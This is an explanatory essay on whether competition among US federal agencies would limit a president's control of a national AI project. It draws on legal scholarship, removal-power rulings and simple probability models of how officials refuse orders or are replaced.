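# Would rivalry among federal agencies limit a president's control of a national AI project?

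## The agencies, the president and what counts as a check

A national AI project is a programme to build or run the most capable AI systems under federal direction. The United States has no such project in December 2026, but different agencies hold pieces of one. The Pentagon has classified networks and by far the largest budget, the intelligence agencies have secret data, the Energy Department has supercomputers and nuclear laboratories, and a small office in the Commerce Department tests new models. These agencies compete for authority, money, information and missions, and political scientists call this competition bureaucratic rivalry.

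All of these agencies also belong to the executive branch, which the president heads. Their competition might limit what a president could do with a national AI project, or it might help the president control it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from a nonprofit that opposes such a project, lists an authoritarian power grab among the ways a project could fail. People who favour a project have the same reason to care who could stop its misuse.

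Control of a project can be spread among agencies while the president still has power over all of it. Five departments might each hold a piece, for example, and each might hand it over if the president asked. An organisation chart is enough to show whether control is spread, but whether any of it is beyond the president's power depends on law, money and how officials behave under pressure.

### Three forms a project could take

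Barnett and Scher name three routes to a national project. The government could nationalise the companies that develop AI, start its own project, or form a partnership with private firms. When considering presidential control, it helps to separate partnerships into companies working under federal contract and a consortium. Nationalisation and a new government project both end in a single government body.

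Contracting, in which companies build the models and agencies pay to use them, is the form of national AI project furthest along. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June Trump set terms for such deals in the directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must ensure, by contract clause or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade a system the military depends on, or materially change it without federal approval. Trump's stated reason was to protect soldiers. The requirement also takes away a company's ability to obstruct a president by withholding its model.

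Members of a consortium keep their own staff and property and pool some of their computing, data and money. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific research. It has a consortium of around 70 organisations, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support to the mission as a whole, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Teams that win the mission's funding typically own what they invent, and the government gets rights to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

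There is no single government body for a national AI project. The White House directive lets agencies develop AI internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, but it doesn't set up a programme to do so, and no agency has announced its own frontier model (a model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far). The Pentagon's AI office took the name Super Intelligence Office in November, but its work hasn't changed. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists a data platform, the Maven military software and a hub for generative AI models.

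A voluntary safety accord that six companies signed with Trump in September fits none of these forms. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies have now accepted dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees. But they still decide for themselves what to build.

Barnett and Scher ask how a partnership might become a fully nationalised project, and whether a national project would be a single effort or several within one organisation. The second question matters a good deal for rivalry, because two laboratories inside one government body would still compete, but they would both answer to the same director.

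### Who holds what, and who answers to whom

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, runs the armed forces and holds the agreements with the eight AI companies. It also writes many of the rules it works under, but a president who dislikes one can order a new one. The White House directive, for example, gave the secretary 90 days to revise the department's standing policy on autonomous weapons. The chain of command is short. The head of the Super Intelligence Office reports to an under secretary, Emil Michael, who reports to the secretary, who reports to the president.

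The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified systems. Its director has two superiors below the president. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so he takes orders from the Secretary of War. It also belongs to the intelligence community, a group of eighteen federal organisations, where the Director of National Intelligence sets its priorities and shapes its budget. The NSA is sometimes a contender itself and sometimes acts for another contender, and Trump treated it both ways in the White House directive. For a strategy on AI risk, he named the NSA's director alongside the two superiors. For methods of testing AI, he gave the job to the Secretary of War, "through the NSA Director".

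Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) after the 11 September 2001 attacks to make the intelligence agencies work together. The DNI draws up the intelligence budget and oversees the president's daily briefing, but most of the agencies he oversees sit inside other departments, and he does not command them. He therefore needs the president's backing more than a cabinet secretary with an army or a laboratory does. Trump gave the present director, Jay Clayton, strong backing in October by making him head of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that the job takes Clayton into domestic technology and economic policy. Because the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), Trump can remove Clayton from the job as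 easily as he appointed him.

The Energy Department designs and maintains the country's nuclear warheads and owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Most of this work is done in its 17 national laboratories. Contractors, including universities and companies, run all but one of them. Most of the laboratories' scientists are not federal employees, so the president cannot dismiss them directly. He has to act through the Secretary of Energy, who can change a contract or award it to someone else. Ten of the laboratories together have 28,445 staff and an operating budget of $9.8 billion, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026). The department also has its own agreements with AI companies, and its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the partners.

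Commerce licenses exports of sensitive technology, which gives it legal power over AI companies. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in press reports since November), whose staff test frontier models on an appropriation of $10 million a year. No one in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Commerce formally made the 2026 decision to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but by Transformer's account the decision came out of a contest among people the president listens to, and CAISI's evaluations had little influence. CAISI answers to the Secretary of Commerce through the institute that contains it. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to two unnamed former officials in ABC News' *Staff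 at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The National Security Council (NSC) is a statutory body that the president chairs, with the secretaries of state, defence and energy among its members. Its White House staff prepare options, press the departments for answers and carry decisions back to them. The staff should not count as another contender, even though they often quarrel with the departments and sometimes win. They have no troops, laboratories or supercomputers, and their chief, the national security adviser, needs no Senate confirmation and serves only as long as the president wishes. Any matter they take from the Pentagon moves into the president's own office, whereas a mission the Pentagon takes from the Energy Department makes the Pentagon bigger.

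The White House directive has the same pattern. The heads of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the NSA write the strategy on AI risk. The president's national security and science advisers, along with his budget and cyber directors, then review it before publication. Like any staff, NSC aides can suppress a memo or slant a briefing, but they cannot withhold a resource that the president needs to act.

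### Four grades of check

A check is anything that lets an agency block, delay or expose a presidential decision, or make such a decision harder to reach or carry out. Advice that the president can ignore, such as CAISI's test results, is not a check, however expert it is. Some checks are much stronger than others.

The strongest check is an agency's refusal to give consent that the president needs. An agency has this check only if a statute gives the decision to a particular official there, or if the agency holds something that nobody else can supply. An official who withholds a signature the law requires stops the order, at least until the president finds someone who will sign, whereas a general counsel who writes that the order is unwise has only given advice. How easily the president can find a willing signer depends on his legal power to dismiss officials (the removal power). The White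 House directive, like most documents of its kind, ends with a clause that preserves whatever authority the law grants to a department or its head. If an agency can veto anything in the directive, that power probably comes from a statute and falls under this clause.

Delay is a weaker check because it is temporary. Officials can ask for one more legal review or let a joint paper wait for its last signature. This is a check only if they actually hold up the plan, rather than just advise that it needs more time. A six-month delay may be enough if the decision matters only before an election or during a war. Presidents know this, and most of the tasks in the White House directive have a deadline of 90 or 120 days.

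Disclosure takes the dispute to Congress, the courts or the public, none of whom work for the president. A warning about a model is only advice while it stays in a closed memo to the Oval Office, but it becomes a check when a congressional committee receives it. Its effect depends on what the recipients then do, such as cutting off money or granting an injunction. Officials also need a channel for disclosure, and the president may be able to close it. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News, but noticing their absence did not give them the findings.

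The weakest grade of check leaves the president free to act but makes acting more politically damaging. A secretary can provide this check by resigning and explaining why on television, which gives the president's opponents an argument that a private objection would not. The damage may be slight for a president who has no further election to fight and a loyal party in Congress.

This ranking is rough. A disclosure that moves Congress to end a programme binds harder than a signature that arrives a week late.

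### Two claims about rivalry

One view is that no president can commandeer several rival agencies at once if each has its own resources. Every department has its own statutes, career staff and supporters in Congress, and an improper order that needs several departments must involve many officials, any of whom may refuse or leak it. Separate budgets are a further constraint. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, FedScoop reported, and a president has no general power to fill such a gap with Pentagon money. An agency that has lost a mission also has a motive to look for faults in the winner's work and report them to friendly legislators, a form of scrutiny that a single agency in charge of everything would not face. Legal scholars who hold a version of this view speak of an internal separation of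 powers.

The opposing view starts from the fact that the rival agencies all answer to the president. The Secretary of Energy works for him, unlike Congress and the courts. When two departments deadlock, the dispute goes to the White House, and the president decides a matter he might never have heard about if one agency had controlled it outright. Each side also tells him what the other would rather keep quiet. Officials who want the next mission have reason to please the president, because he assigns it. An agency that fears losing its place to a competitor may volunteer to carry out a dubious order that an agency with a secure monopoly could safely refuse.

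These views conflict less directly than they seem to, because the first is mostly about what agencies can withhold and the second mostly about what their leaders want. A feud between the Pentagon and the Energy Department could make both less willing to share with each other and more eager to serve the president. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the president needs both agencies or only one.

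### Complementary and substitute agencies

Suppose a restaurant owner wants to serve oysters that the staff think have gone off. If only one cook knows how to open oysters and only the storeman has a key to the cold room, the owner needs both, and either can stop the dish by refusing. If three cooks can open oysters and each has a key, the owner can ask around until one agrees, and refusals from the other two won't stop the dish. If the cooks are also competing for the best shifts, one of them will probably agree sooner.

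Agencies are complementary when each holds something the others cannot supply, like the cook and the storeman, so all must act for an order to be carried out. They are substitutes when any one of them can do the job, like the three cooks, so the president can pick a willing one. Overlapping jurisdiction, in which two or more agencies have authority over the same matter, can therefore limit the president by adding a veto if every agency must approve, or help the president by adding another agency that may be willing if each can act alone.

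The same two agencies can be complements for one order and substitutes for another. An order that involves both nuclear weapons design and military operations needs the Energy Department and the Pentagon together. But both departments have agreements with AI companies, so either might be able to carry out a task that needs only a capable commercial model.

A president who has had trouble with an agency can also arrange for others to hold what it alone controls. Several provisions of the White House directive come close to this, though the reasons Trump gave were speed and less dependence on single suppliers. Agencies are to buy models from several vendors, make the systems they build or adapt available across the national security agencies where possible, and set up joint exchanges of data and models. There are good practical reasons for these measures, and officials may carry them out only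 in part. To the extent that they succeed, though, agencies will have less that others lack, and one agency's refusal will block less.

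## What the law says: agencies as checks, and the president's power to overrule them

An agency can hold what a president needs but have no legal right to withhold it. Lawyers disagree about how much legal power agencies should have to refuse. *Internal Separation of Powers* (Katyal 2006), an essay on the war on terror, makes the best-known case for giving them more. Neal Katyal, a law professor, had recently been lead counsel in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, in which the Supreme Court rejected President George W. Bush's military commissions for suspected terrorists.

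### Katyal's case for friction

Katyal starts from the premise that Congress has largely stopped checking the president, and he attributes this to the difficulty of overriding a veto. If a president reads a vague statute as granting him a power that Congress never meant to give, the reading may survive a lawsuit, because courts often defer to presidents in foreign affairs. Congress could once cancel some executive decisions by its own vote, but the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in 1983. Congress now has to pass a bill, and if the president vetoes it, overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. A little over a third of one chamber is therefore enough to protect the president's reading. Members know this, so most of them don't try to reverse it, and members of the president's own party have little wish to.

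If Congress won't check the president, Katyal argues, other parts of the executive branch should do some of the checking. He would give agencies partly overlapping jurisdiction, so that they have to argue with each other before a question reaches the president. If the State Department and the Pentagon have to persuade each other, he expects a better decision than a circle of loyalists would produce. But much of this argument is about giving the president better information, which doesn't restrain him. Katyal's main historical example is Franklin Roosevelt, who learned more by giving officials overlapping jobs than any of them wanted to tell him, but was hardly limited by it.

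To make friction between agencies a stronger check on the president, Katyal wants officials who are willing to disagree. In 2006, civil service law made career staff hard to fire, but political appointees still controlled many of their promotions, and the number of appointees had grown. The Pentagon had 12 Senate-confirmed posts in 1947, when Congress wrote the National Security Act, and 44 in 1999. Katyal's model is the diplomatic corps, the Foreign Service, where impartial boards decide promotions. Diplomats who disagree with a policy can send an objection to the secretary of state through a "Dissent Channel". In most cases the State Department must acknowledge the objection within two days and give a substantive reply within two months.

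He also proposes that Congress require the president to consult the relevant agencies before acting, if time allows, and to report certain decisions. A president who decided that a treaty on warfare did not apply to a conflict, for example, would have to notify Congress and explain why. Bush made such a decision about the Geneva Conventions in February 2002, and the public learned its basis only two years later, through a leak.

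When agencies disagree about what the law allows, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) decides. Political appointees run OLC, which also advises the president. Katyal would have OLC keep advising the president but let a new Director of Adjudication settle the disputes. The Director would serve four-year terms that straddle presidential elections, and the president could dismiss her only for cause, meaning a fault in how she did the job, not disagreement with him. The president could still overrule her, but he might have to tell Congress when he did.

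None of these devices gives an agency a veto. The right to be consulted only lets it give advice, and reports to Congress just make it politically harder for the president to overrule it. Katyal kept the checks modest on purpose because he accepts that the president should control the executive branch, values speed in a crisis, and worries that stronger checks would cause gridlock whenever the president's opponents control Congress.

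### Why overlap failed after 2001

The Bush administration already had overlapping agencies, but Katyal concedes that they did little to restrain it. A strong president, he writes, "can stymie two agencies almost as easily as he can stymie one". He gives three reasons. White House officials cut agencies out of decisions, and hid the final details of the military commissions from the secretary of state, Colin Powell, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice. When the White House did consult agencies, political pressure distorted what they said. And OLC, which should have judged disputes neutrally, acted as the president's advocate. Katyal's *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) lists the OLC positions that the Supreme Court had since rejected, including those on military commissions, detainees' access to the courts and the basic protections of the Geneva Conventions.

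Elizabeth Magill, also a law professor, doubts in *Can Process Cure Substance?* (2006) that a better process would have changed much. She points to the February 2002 decision that the Third Geneva Convention did not cover Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees. The State Department's legal adviser, William Taft, answered OLC's draft opinion with a forty-page memo. He and OLC's John Yoo argued through several more rounds, and Powell's request to reconsider went to the president. In Magill's account, the administration heard the dissenters and they "just lost."

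Katyal is right about the military commissions, where a duty to consult would have brought Powell into a discussion from which the White House had excluded him. Magill is right about the Geneva Conventions. Powell had already objected in writing, so a duty to consult would have added nothing, and he could not stop the decision because the president did not need the State Department's signature. If Congress made the president consult CAISI before a national AI project deployed a frontier model, CAISI could likewise object but could not stop the deployment.

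Some dissent did change policy. Jack Goldsmith, who took over OLC in 2003, told the Pentagon to stop relying on one of the office's interrogation memos, and in 2004 he withdrew another. Goldsmith had leverage that Taft lacked, because other agencies wanted OLC's approval as legal cover and could not easily get it elsewhere. That made OLC a complementary agency for this purpose, while Taft's State Department was only a critic.

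In *Political Checks on a Politicized Presidency* (2006), the political scientist William Howell disputes Katyal's picture of Congress too. He notes that Congress may be silent because it agrees with the president. Congress can also restrain him without passing a law, because hearings, investigations and public criticism make it politically harder for him to act. In half a century of data that Howell studied with Jon Pevehouse, presidents facing strong and unified opponents in Congress used military force less often and took longer to start. Howell calls internal checks "fifth-best" at most, behind Congress, the courts, the public and even international organisations.

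His most damaging point against the idea that rivalry restrains presidents is that presidents can create the overlap themselves. A new president who distrusts an agency may find it easier to build another, staffed with people who share his views, than to reform or abolish the old one. As successive presidents do this, agencies accumulate. Someone who counted them might conclude that rivalry had limited the president, when he had in fact found a substitute for an agency that resisted him.

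The *Yale Law Journal* also published a response by Christopher Yoo, who co-wrote a history of the unitary executive. *Can Interagency Dialogue Serve as the New Separation of Powers?* describes Katyal's reforms as an attempt to confine the president's discretion without violating the Constitution. Whether stronger versions would violate it depends on how much control over the executive branch the Constitution gives the president.

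### The democratic objection

According to the theory of the unitary executive, all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct and remove those who use it. The democratic argument for the theory is that voters elect the president but cannot vote out an appointed official, such as the NSA's general counsel, who obstructs what they voted for.

Elena Kagan made a more practical case in *Presidential Administration* (2001), written after she worked in Bill Clinton's White House and before she became a Supreme Court justice. She argued that agencies drift into inertia when left to themselves, and that only the president can change policy coherently across all of them. She added that presidential control lets the public see who is in charge and hold him responsible. She also proposed that when a statute gives a power to a cabinet secretary, courts should normally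 assume that the president may tell the secretary how to use it.

Katyal replies that Kagan was writing about domestic policy, at a time when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Many national security decisions are secret, and voters cannot punish decisions they never hear about. A president near the end of his time in office also has less reason to fear voters, and he may discount harms that will appear after he leaves. Career officials will still be there then, so they have more reason to raise those harms. A classified AI project would have the same problems of secrecy and short-term thinking as the war on terror, and they might be worse because few people outside the project would understand what the models could do.

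An official's reason for resisting also matters. An official who refuses to sign because a statute forbids the act is upholding a decision of Congress, which voters also elected. The democratic objection seems right, though, when an official stalls a lawful order because she thinks the policy is foolish, since she is substituting her judgement for the president's. In practice she will usually say that her reason is legal, and someone has to decide whether it is.

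A check on the president is weak if the person who enforces it works for the president. In *The Interdependent Relationship Between Internal and External Separation of Powers* (2009), Gillian Metzger argued that checks inside the executive branch and checks by Congress and the courts depend on each other. Congress writes the laws that protect officials and funds their offices, and judges enforce the procedures that agencies must follow. Congress and the courts in turn need the records and warnings that officials produce.

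Jon Michaels, another legal scholar, reaches a similar conclusion from history. In *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, he treats checks inside agencies as the modern form of an old commitment to divide state power, whatever shape that power takes. The rivals he describes are the political appointees who lead an agency, its career civil servants and the members of the public who take part in its proceedings. In later work he gives Congress and the courts the job of keeping these groups in balance. That would take a lot of work, because, as Shah points out in *Toward an Intra-Agency Separation of Powers*, the groups are relatively bad at protecting their own territory from one another. A classified AI project would also have no public proceedings, so the public could not serve as one of the three rivals.

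Congress can create a stronger check by splitting a single decision between agencies. *The Statutory Separation of Powers* (2019) examines such arrangements in energy policy, where the secretary of energy may propose certain rules for electricity markets but only the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can adopt them. In 2017 Trump's energy secretary, Rick Perry, proposed a rule that would have raised payments to coal and nuclear plants. The commissioners rejected it unanimously in January 2018, although Trump had appointed four of the five. This was a check of the strongest grade because the plan needed the commissioners' consent and nobody else could supply it. The article also warns that a president can use divided authority to his own advantage. In 2018 Trump could not fire the commissioners for refusing, a protection they may since have lost.

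### Whom the president can dismiss

The Constitution provides for the appointment of senior officials, but impeachment is the only means of removing them that it mentions. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require a president to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), it held that Congress could bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The justices reasoned that the commission's work was mostly legislative and judicial in nature rather than executive. Congress later created many more commissions on the same assumption.

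In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). A district court ordered the reinstatement of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, but the government took the case to the Supreme Court and won 6–3 on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. He wrote that officials who use the president's power must be removable by him: "Then, and only then, can they remain accountable to the President", according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into a licence to defy them. Kagan, who had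 praised presidential control of agencies 25 years earlier, joined the dissent.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the limits of *Trump v. Slaughter*. The ruling does not cover agencies with no executive power, but few will qualify. The Court said executive power includes issuing rules that bind private parties, judging cases inside the agency and suing on behalf of the United States. The justices did not decide whether the ruling covers some specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, or whether the president can directly remove "inferior officers", who work under a superior and are often appointed by a department head.

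The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling broadly, as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal because of the central bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower finding, that the administration had not let Governor Lisa Cook argue her side. On either reading, she keeps her post while the lower courts hear her case.

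*Slaughter* changes little directly for the agencies that hold pieces of a national AI project. One person leads each of them, and presidents could already dismiss a secretary of war, a secretary of energy or a Director of National Intelligence at will. The ruling matters more for new bodies that Congress might create. Congress probably could no longer put frontier models under a commission whose members the president could not fire, if that commission regulated companies. Katyal's Director of Adjudication would also be legally vulnerable, at least if the president could remove the Director only for cause. Katyal already thought the Constitution might well require presidential control of the post, and argued that the president's right to overrule the Director would satisfy that requirement.

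Congress can also require consent in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a statute could stop a commission from acting without a quorum, or require a supermajority vote. A president could fire a commissioner who withheld her vote, but he would then need the Senate to confirm a successor before the commission could do what he wanted. Congress can also create an office of its own. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist" them on the president. An office that tested frontier models for Congress might therefore survive, though it could only report what it found. Either reform would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, a problem Katyal described in 2006.

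Firing an agency head helps a president only if he can fill the post with someone willing to carry out his orders. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, an acting head must normally be the previous head's deputy, an official the Senate has confirmed for another job, or a senior employee who has worked at the agency for at least 90 days. An acting head can usually serve for up to 210 days. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers vacancies created by firing. If it does, the president may need only one loyal Senate-confirmed official, from anywhere in the government, to fill the post.

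Inspectors general, who investigate fraud and abuse inside agencies, report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. In 2006 Katyal counted more than fifty and thought them well insulated, but too busy with mismanagement to check policy. Congress has never limited the president's reasons for dismissing them. It only requires him to notify Congress 30 days ahead and, since 2022, to give detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing either, including those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department. Eight sued. In September 2025 a federal district judge, Ana Reyes, held that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could send the notice and fire them again a month later.

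Career civil servants have stronger formal rights. Most can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the board's own members have probably lost their protection from removal if the Congressional Research Service is right about how far *Slaughter* reaches. Congress also excluded CIA employees from this appeal system, along with all NSA employees except some veterans. The protection is therefore weakest in some of the agencies that a secret AI project would rely on.

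Trump is also weakening job protections for career staff. On his first day back in office, he revived a plan to move those who influence policy into a category now called Schedule Policy/Career, in which they lose the right to appeal if they are fired. The government's personnel office adopted a final rule in February 2026 and estimated that it would cover about 50,000 posts. Unions have challenged the plan in court. Part of the dispute is whether Congress's exemption for policy-making posts covers career staff or only political appointees. The Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning in *Slaughter* could also extend to civil service tenure.

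### Other ways around a resisting agency

Instead of dismissing an official, which attracts attention, a president can often give the task to someone else. If the task exists only because a president ordered it, he can reassign it himself, as Trump could with the strategy on AI risk that he assigned in the White House directive. If Congress gave the function to one department, as it did with nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act, he cannot formally transfer it unless Congress changes the law. Presidents once had a statutory power to reorganise departments themselves, but it lapsed in 1984. Few statutes yet assign work on frontier models to a specific agency, so a president has more freedom to choose a willing agency for AI than for nuclear weapons.

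The president can also have an official's security clearance revoked. She then loses access to classified work, and often her job if it requires a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the merits of such a decision. Congress has forbidden agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, but an employee who suspects retaliation has to complain mainly within the executive branch, to her own agency and to inspectors general. Nobody can work on a classified AI project without a clearance, so revoking one may be the quickest way to remove an objector.

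A legal objection is harder to sustain if the president decides what the law means. In February 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14215, which makes his and the attorney general's interpretations of law authoritative for the whole executive branch. No employee may present a different view as the position of the United States without permission. The order also brought most independent commissions' major regulations under White House review. Democratic Party committees sued because they feared for the independence of the Federal Election Commission. In June 2025 a district judge dismissed the case because they had not shown a concrete and imminent injury, without deciding whether the order is lawful.

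Presidents had been gaining this kind of control for some time. In *The Law Presidents Make*, Renan (2017) finds that formal, binding OLC opinions were prominent only briefly. Lawyers, policymakers and political leaders now settle more of these legal questions informally, among themselves. A neutral arbiter like the one Katyal wanted might never see many of the important disputes.

Still, a president's interpretation does not bind judges or change a statute. A court can reject it if someone with standing sues, although people harmed by a secret AI system may not know they have a case. An official who relies on a bad interpretation may also face prosecution. The Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity for official acts in 2024, but that immunity does not cover their subordinates. However, a president can pardon them for federal crimes, which considerably weakens the threat of prosecution.

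Congress has kept more control over money. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, and agencies may use an appropriation only for the purposes that Congress gave it. A president therefore can't punish the Energy Department by giving its laboratories' budget to the Pentagon. He has more freedom to move money within a single department. Each year Congress lets the Pentagon shift several billion dollars between its accounts for unforeseen military needs, though not to items that Congress has refused to fund. In 2019 Trump used this authority to move $2.5 billion towards a border wall. Lower courts ruled against him, but the Supreme Court let construction continue during the litigation.

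The law restricts a president's power to withhold money more in theory than it has recently in practice. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel an appropriation must ask Congress, and must release the money if Congress has not agreed within 45 days of session. In August 2025 Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. The next month the Supreme Court let him keep withholding most of it for the time being. The majority thought the Act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit. If a laboratory or testing office lost its money in this way, it could have a good legal argument but nobody able to enforce the law in time.

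### Who may decide and who will comply

Statutes and court rulings are good evidence of who has the legal authority to decide. As the agencies stand now, the president or someone he can dismiss has that authority for most choices in a national AI project. The main exceptions are decisions that need an appropriation, a Senate vote, or a signature that Congress requires from a particular official. In the last case, the president may be able to replace the official.

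The same sources are much weaker evidence of who will comply. Trump broke the law when he dismissed the inspectors general, but they still lost their jobs. Bush had the power to dismiss both Taft, who fought the Geneva decision and lost, and Goldsmith, whose objections led to real changes. The differences between their offices explain only part of this. Jay Bybee, who led OLC before Goldsmith, had signed the torture memo that Goldsmith withdrew in 2004. Both men ran the office under the same president and had the same legal power to refuse.

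## What formal models predict: when rivals block a president and when they help him

Nobody can know in advance whether an official will sign, as Bybee did, or object, as Goldsmith did. But if we treat compliance as a matter of chance, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate the president's odds of success under different arrangements of agencies.

### Five agencies and one improper order

Suppose a president gives an improper order to five agencies, and the head of each refuses with probability 0.3, whatever the others do. If the agencies are complements, all five must act for the order to succeed. Each complies with probability 0.7, so the order succeeds with probability 0.7⁵, about 0.17. If they are substitutes, any one of them can carry out the order, so it fails only when all five refuse and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, about 0.998.

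With a single agency, the president would have succeeded with probability 0.7. Adding four agencies cut that probability by about three quarters in one arrangement and made success almost certain in the other, although the officials were equally willing to refuse in both.

The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often agency heads refuse improper orders. But as long as refusal is possible and not certain, each extra agency whose consent the president needs lowers his chances, and each extra agency that could act alone raises them.

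Many real orders would fall between these extremes. If one of the five agencies is indispensable and any of the other four can do the rest, the order succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.3⁴), or 0.69, almost the same as with one agency. With two indispensable agencies, the probability falls to 0.48. How constrained the president is in a national AI project therefore depends much more on how many agencies he cannot do without than on how many are involved.

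The figure of 0.17 also assumes that the president accepts the first refusal, but he can usually dismiss an official who refuses. Suppose he can fill each post up to three times, and each appointee still refuses with probability 0.3. He then fails to find someone willing for a given post only if three appointees in a row refuse, which has a probability of 0.027. He succeeds in all five posts with probability 0.973⁵, or about 0.87. If he instead screens appointees for loyalty at the start, and this cuts the chance of refusal to 0.05, the order succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, without any firings.

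Replacing officials still takes time and attracts publicity. In this example, there is an 83% chance that at least one official refuses, and the president would need about two replacements on average before all five posts were held by people who comply. He may need the Senate to confirm some of them, and the people he fires can tell Congress why. Screening attracts less attention because the people who would have refused never get the job and have nothing to disclose.

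The calculation treats the five decisions as independent, but agency heads may read the same legal opinion or hope for the same pardon. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* describes the same problem in engineering, where adding backups cannot push the risk of total failure below the risk of an event that disables them all. If one Justice Department opinion settled the matter for all five heads, they would all comply or all refuse, and the order would succeed with probability 0.7 in either arrangement. Compared with independent decisions, this would help a president who needs all five signatures and hurt one who needs only one agency.

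| Assumption | All five must act | Any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Each refuses with probability 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.998 |
| President may fill each post up to three times | 0.87 | above 0.999 |
| Screening cuts refusal to 0.05 | 0.77 | above 0.999 |
| All five decide alike | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Requiring consent also stops orders that should go through. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared organisations whose members sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval at every level. In a "polyarchy", a project that one reviewer rejects can still win approval from another. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) shows that if two reviewers each approve a project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer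 bad projects but rejects more good ones. If each of the five agency heads wrongly refused a sensible, lawful order 5% of the time, five vetoes would stop 23% of such orders, along with 83% of the improper ones.

Disclosure differs from refusal because one leak may be enough. Suppose each agency head who receives the improper order reports it to Congress with probability 0.1. If the agencies are complementary, the president has to tell all five, and the chance that Congress hears is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If they are substitutes, he can stop at the first one that agrees, and nine times in ten he will have asked no more than two. Complementary agencies therefore expose him to more potential witnesses as well as more vetoes.

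### Duplicate agencies

Landau, a political scientist, disputed the view, often held by administrative reformers, that duplication is waste. His 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. An organisation without duplication can't compensate for a failure in this way. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on Landau's argument, gives the example of a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time, so that the whole process works only 37% of the time.

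Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985). In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he imagines a car with two independent braking circuits, either of which can stop the car. If each fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. In general, if each of n independent units fails with probability Q, at least one works with probability 1 − Qⁿ.

This is the same formula as the one for five substitute agencies. In redundancy theory, an agency fails when it doesn't do what its superiors want, so an official's refusal to do something improper for them counts as a failure, and duplication protects the president against it. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, openly take the superior's side, treating any departure from the president's stated national security goals as pathological, whatever the merits of the goals. They also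 list political reliability among the reasons a leader might want redundant forces.

Agencies sometimes create the duplicates themselves, so a president doesn't always have to. Blanken and Lepore describe how the Air Force and the Army each developed a medium-range missile in the 1950s, the Thor and the Jupiter, which one general called "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet." They attribute the duplication to the services' desire to expand. This kind of rivalry can turn complementary agencies into substitutes, because each tries to acquire what the other has.

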